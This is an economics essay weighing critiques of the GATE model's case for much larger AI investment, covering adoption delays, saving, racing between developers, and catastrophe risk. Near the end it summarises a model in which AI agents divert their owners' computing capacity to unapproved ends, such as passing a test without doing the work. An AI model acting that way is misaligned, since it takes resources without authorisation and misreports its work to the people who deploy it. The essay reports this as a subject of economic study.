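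In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell argues that full automation would mean replacing nearly all of today's capital with different equipment. Fradkin compares this with electric cars, which still haven't replaced the other cars on the road. The world's car factories make roughly 90 million vehicles a year. At that rate, building one robot for every two of the world's 3.6 billion workers would take about 20 years.

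But expensive robots could still be a very good investment. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, does one person's work and loses 15 percent of its value each year. An owner who requires an 8 percent return needs it to earn $4,600 a year, while the average worker produces about $30,000. So the need for robots delays the gains from full automation and makes them more expensive, but doesn't remove them.

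AI could also automate a lot of work without robots. Benzell supposes, for the sake of argument, that it could take over 25 percent of work with no new physical equipment. In GATE's formulas, increasing the share of automated tasks from 10 to 25 percent raises output by up to 35 percent if workers can change jobs and 20 percent if they can't. The smaller gain is $22 trillion a year, nearly as much as the planner's AI budget for 2025.

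Data may be a harder limit. GATE leaves it out, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may run out of public training data and that data on physical tasks can be especially expensive to collect. Fradkin worries that developers could have all the compute they need and still lack the right algorithm. Benzell puts the chance that current kinds of AI system can reach AGI at about 50 percent. In Potlogea and Ho's test, that much doubt lowered the planner's budget by only about a third, but the test assumed that AI would reach at least 30 percent of tasks. If progress stopped sooner, most of the early spending would be wasted.

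Other critics think GATE is too pessimistic about AI. Greenblatt objects that AI might speed up the construction of chip factories, or even find a way around the existing chip industry. GATE also rules out AI that rapidly improves its own software, unless the whole economy is growing implausibly fast, and it leaves out inventions outside AI. Potlogea and Ho cite the criticism from both directions as a reason to take their results seriously.

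The two kinds of criticism don't cancel out, because faster progress doesn't always justify a larger budget today. If AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms, each chip would eventually do more work and so be more valuable. But the planner would also need fewer chips to reach full automation, so it would have less reason to pay a thousand times the normal price to get them quickly.

Including wider inventions has a similarly mixed effect. In Ye and colleagues' combined model of AI and the climate, which includes them, the best investment rate falls over time when AI only speeds up innovation, because new ideas become harder to find. When AI only automates tasks, the rate generally rises. With both effects, it falls first and rises later. The model's best rates for 2100 are all below GATE's, so including wider inventions doesn't necessarily raise the recommended rate further.

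### Slow adoption, regulation and scarce resources

Studies of individual tasks consistently find that AI saves people 20 to 50 percent of their time, according to a Bank for International Settlements report described by Fortune (2026). A company still has to work out new procedures, adopt new software and retrain staff to turn that time into more output. Companies usually spend years on changes that don't show up in measured output before the gains come, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve.

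Semafor reported in May 2026 that Goldman Sachs economists saw companies' spending on reorganization and software rising alongside hardware spending and reaching a similar size. They put hardware spending at about $700 billion for 2026. Counting both would bring the total to around $1.4 trillion, an eighteenth of GATE's $25 trillion. But that total would include a cost that GATE leaves out, because its planner can use AI for a task as soon as the AI is capable of it.

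Delayed adoption alone can't explain the gap. When the economy and the gains from AI both grow by 20 percent a year, an extra year of those gains loses about 14 percent of its present value for every year the planner has to wait, so a five-year delay would halve that value. The planner would cut its budget to the $381 billion that the five largest companies spent in 2025 only if extra compute lost about 96 percent of its value, which would take a delay of about 22 years. If growth were only 2 percent a year, the delay would have to exceed 50 years.

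Regulation could keep AI out of some jobs permanently. Epoch AI gives lawyers and judges as examples. In GATE, a law that reserved 20 percent of all tasks for people would act like the 80 percent ceiling described earlier, and output could still rise 14-fold, or 3.5-fold with ρ at −5.

GATE uses a single value of ρ, so it applies the same complementarity to every pair of tasks, even pairs as unrelated as trimming a hedge and pouring a latte. Benzell thinks this hides the real problem, which is that most tasks may be fairly easy to substitute for one another, but the few that aren't will hold the economy back. He recommends that users choose values of ρ that make tasks close complements.

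He also suggests making output in GATE's production function depend more heavily on the fixed resource, which could stand for land, energy or people with rare talents. The table shows what could happen if this resource accounted for 10 percent of the economy's inputs and everything else became unlimited. The right-hand column shows what GATE's household would pay each year to have full automation in nine years instead of ten.

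| How hard the resource is to replace | Highest possible output | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| The resource has no role (GATE's default) | No limit | $12 trillion |
| Fairly hard (ρ = −1) | 10 times today's | $8 trillion |
| Very hard (ρ = −5) | 1.6 times today's | $2.5 trillion |

A very scarce resource reduces the payment almost fivefold, even though AI can do every task. Nobody has good evidence on which row is closest to the truth. Such scarcity would weaken GATE's result more than slow adoption does, because it would limit how much the household can ever gain.

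### Whether households would save as the planner does

Benzell mainly objects to the representative household. Real people save while they work and spend their savings in old age. Young people earn most of the wages, and older people own most of the capital. Full automation moves all income from wages to capital, and therefore from savers to spenders. According to Sachs et al., such a shift is unlikely to have major effects in a model with one household that lives forever, but it can matter a great deal when workers and owners of capital save different amounts.

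Suppose an economy has an income of $100. Young workers earn 65 percent of it and save 40 percent of their wages, while retired people save nothing, so total saving is $26. AI then raises income to $130 but cuts the workers' share to 30 percent. Wages fall to $39 and saving falls to $15.60, so investment drops by 40 percent even though income has risen by 30 percent.

This could eventually make everyone poorer. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Benzell and colleagues in which lower wages reduce saving until the capital stock shrinks. The first generation gains from automation, but later ones can lose.

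The effect could also be the opposite if owners of capital save a larger share of their income than workers do, as in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. Sachs and Benzell found that a large improvement in robots can make people better off in the long run even when a small one makes them worse off, and that redistribution between generations can ensure that every generation benefits.

Life-cycle saving is also a poor explanation for the gap in the first year, before automation has much effect on wages. The world saves about 27 percent of its output, or $30 trillion a year, and the five companies' capital expenditure in 2025 was little more than 1 percent of that. GATE's planner gets most of its AI budget by redirecting existing investment. Real savings belong to people, companies and governments in many countries, who don't agree on where the money should go. Benzell points out that governments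 could change total saving by running larger or smaller deficits, which GATE doesn't model.

Savers may also fear that they won't be allowed to keep the returns. Potlogea and Ho mention punitive taxes on unusually high profits as one possible reason for low investment. According to Benzell, governments might need the money because a rapid AI transition could leave many people without work, start an arms race and raise the interest rates on government debt. Taxes would then be highest in the futures where AI had succeeded.

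The program in the earlier example costs $10 trillion now and yields $5 trillion a year after eight years. A constant yearly chance of losing that income for good works like a higher discount rate.

| Chance of losing the income, per year | Value of the program's income today |
|---|---|
| 0% | $33 trillion |
| 2% | $22 trillion |
| 5% | $14 trillion |
| 7% | $10 trillion |
| 10% | $7 trillion |

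At 7 percent a year, a program worth three times its cost only breaks even for the company. But society still has the income if a government seizes it, so fear of expropriation is a reason to think companies do invest too little. A different kind of tax could avoid the problem. If a government took 70 percent of the income but also paid 70 percent of the cost, the company would pay $3 trillion for income worth about $10 trillion, and would still go ahead.

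### Whether companies gain what society gains

Even a monopoly would receive only part of what its AI was worth, which fits Fradkin's guess that uncaptured benefits matter more than racing. Suppose each additional digital worker is worth less to customers than the last, by a constant amount, and that digital workers cost nothing to run. A monopolist would earn the most by supplying half as many as customers would take for free. It would receive half of the possible benefit, customers would get a quarter, and the remaining quarter would be lost because the other digital workers would not be supplied.

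Competition brings prices down, but it also makes companies repeat one another's work. Benzell would divide GATE's training figures by five because five leading developers each train similar systems. In GATE, with a fifth as much training compute, AI can do about 11 percent fewer of all tasks while automation is under way. At recent growth rates, developers would make up the difference in about a year. So duplication hardly delays automation, but the world pays five times for much the same thing. It could spend too much on AI and still have less capable systems than the same money could have bought.

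A race can also raise total spending above what the technology is worth. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models companies competing for a few dominant positions and finds that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or around three times when demand responds less to price. In June, the five companies expected to spend $755 billion in 2026. These ratios would put the efficient amount at about $500 billion or $250 billion, and GATE's figure is 50 to 100 times as high.

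The two models differ so much mainly because they assume different payoffs. Rungcharoenkitkul uses company accounts and disclosed deals, which reflect the AI business as it is now, while GATE's planner knows that AI will do every job. If full automation is coming, companies could be racing and still spending far too little.

Companies can also automate too much with AI. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each company automates to take customers from its rivals. When they all do it, none gains market share, and they all earn less than if they had all automated less. The automation is therefore excessive even if we consider only the companies' profits and not the effects on workers.

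A race for a monopoly on AI makes GATE's gap harder to explain. In the simplest kind of all-pay auction, where every bidder pays but only the highest wins, the bids add up on average to the full value of the prize. Companies in such a race might therefore spend as much as half of what AI is worth to society. If they expected the payoff that GATE's planner foresees, and could raise the money, they should already be spending trillions. They are spending less, which suggests that they doubt the payoff, expect others to receive most of it, or can't build fast enough.

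### Whether more investment is good on balance

GATE's planner counts the benefits of AI but none of the harms except waste heat. Golub says AI research might cause political instability and loss of control of weapons and biological hazards. The companies that pay for research don't bear most of these harms, just as they don't receive all of the benefits. So Golub doesn't think it's obvious that they do too little research, and says slowing down might be good for society. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that use AI agents without checking what they do, since those companies keep the gains while everyone shares the risk.

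We can use the preferences assumed in GATE to estimate roughly how much risk would be too much. Suppose full automation makes consumption unlimited but might also kill everyone when it arrives.

1. With η at 1.45, the gain from one year of unlimited consumption is worth about 2.2 times what the household consumes in a year now.
2. Suppose that a year of life at today's consumption is worth five times what the household consumes in that year, which is roughly what people's spending on safety implies. A year of life after automation is then worth 7.2 times as much.
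3. At a net discount rate of 4.75 percent, all the years after automation are together worth about 152 times today's yearly consumption.
4. Having automation one year sooner is therefore worth an extra risk of at most 2.2 / 152, or about 1.5 percent.

The planner's first-year budget is worthwhile only if it saves about two years. If saving those two years raised the chance of extinction by more than about 3 percentage points, the household would prefer to wait, even if the speedup cost nothing. A more patient household would accept less risk, because it places more value on the future it could lose. With a net discount rate of 2 percent, it would accept at most about 0.6 percentage points of added risk to save one year.

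AI might also save lives. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, having it a year sooner would justify up to another 0.4 percentage points of risk.

The amount of risk that speed adds is much less certain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 percent. Delay reduces the risk because safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive.

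Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and doesn't present it as an estimate. But even a tenth of the difference between racing and the common rule would be about 7 percentage points, more than the 6 or so that GATE's household would accept to have automation 51 months sooner. Gan's common rule isn't the best pace for society either, because it ignores what customers gain from faster progress and what people outside the three companies lose in a catastrophe.

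The developers in Gan's model slow down by using a smaller share of their compute to make AI more capable, not by buying fewer chips. Their total computing capacity keeps growing. The danger depends on how they use that capacity, so the world could be spending too little on AI safety and too much on capabilities, whatever the right total is.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model, companies hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may use some of it for purposes their owners never approved, such as passing a test without doing the work. The more capacity the agents divert, the greater the chance of an event that destroys part of the economy's output. Each investor ignores its small effect on that chance, so companies can buy too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would make people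 better off.

The result can reverse when the economy has two industries. In Pinter's example, one makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers need both. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and expensive. Useful work then becomes more rewarding for the software industry's agents, and they divert less capacity. Total diversion falls, which means companies had been investing too little in AI for devices. So misaligned AI alone doesn't determine whether investment is too high or too low.

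Pinter also finds that moving some money from AI capacity to checking what agents do can lower the risk without reducing useful output. To judge how serious the problem is now, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible settings, and their central answers implied little diversion. This is weak evidence because nobody has measured these quantities.

### Three readings of the gap

The gap could exist because investors are wrong about AI, because GATE is wrong, or because investors can't capture the gains. In any of these cases, higher spending could be a mistake because of AI's possible harms, which the table leaves out.

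| Reading | Is investment too low? | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors are wrong | Yes | AI investments keep earning far more than investors required, and forecasts of AI income keep turning out too low |
| GATE is wrong | Not necessarily | Training runs pass GATE's thresholds, but AI takes over few new tasks or output barely rises |
| Investors can't capture the gains | Yes | AI's customers become much more productive while AI companies earn ordinary returns, and spending jumps wherever someone guarantees payment |

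Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons investors might be wrong. People dislike bets with unknown odds, expect life to go on as normal and copy one another. The largest companies raised their spending plans repeatedly during 2026. They would do this if they had underestimated AI, but a race between them would have the same effect. For mistakes to explain the whole gap, nearly everyone with money would have to be wrong, including the people who run AI companies and know the technology best.

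GATE is certainly wrong to some extent, as its growth forecast for 2027 shows. The important question is whether the optimal investment in a corrected model would still be much higher than what companies spend.

The evidence is mixed on how much of the gains investors can capture. Oracle has renewed contracts for old chips at higher prices, so the owners of scarce hardware seem to be keeping a good part of its value. That could change once chips are plentiful. The renewals are also weak evidence about the companies that train AI systems, because their competitors can offer something similar.

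GATE can't settle the question because its planner invests enormous sums under many different settings. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the world underinvests, and thinks a model like GATE would show a huge gap 95 percent of the time if the world does underinvest and 80 percent of the time if it doesn't. Seeing the gap should then raise their estimate from 50 percent to only 54 percent.

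The readings can also be true together, and their effects then multiply. In the next table, the 70 percent figure comes from Potlogea and Ho's test of uncertainty, and the effect of slow adoption comes from the calculation above. The last two discounts are invented. The budgets are calculated from GATE's hardware penalty, as before.

| Discounts, added one at a time | Remaining value of extra compute | Best yearly budget |
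|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $25 trillion |
| AI may stop at 30% of tasks | 70% | $16 trillion |
| Adoption takes five years | 35% | $6.2 trillion |
| Companies keep 30% of the benefits | 10.5% | $1.2 trillion |
| Taxes and regulation take 60% of what they keep | 4.2% | $0.37 trillion |

The result is almost exactly what the five companies spent in 2025. The last two numbers were arbitrary, so the match proves nothing, but the calculation shows how a gap this large can arise without a single main cause. That may be why Potlogea and Ho found it so hard to identify one.

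In this example, the world invests too little. Doubt and slow adoption are real limits, so a planner would take them into account and spend $6.2 trillion. Competition and taxes only affect who receives the benefits, but they reduce spending to $0.37 trillion. If those last two discounts instead came from scarce resources and the risk of catastrophe, a planner would also choose $0.37 trillion, and the companies' spending in 2025 would have been about right.
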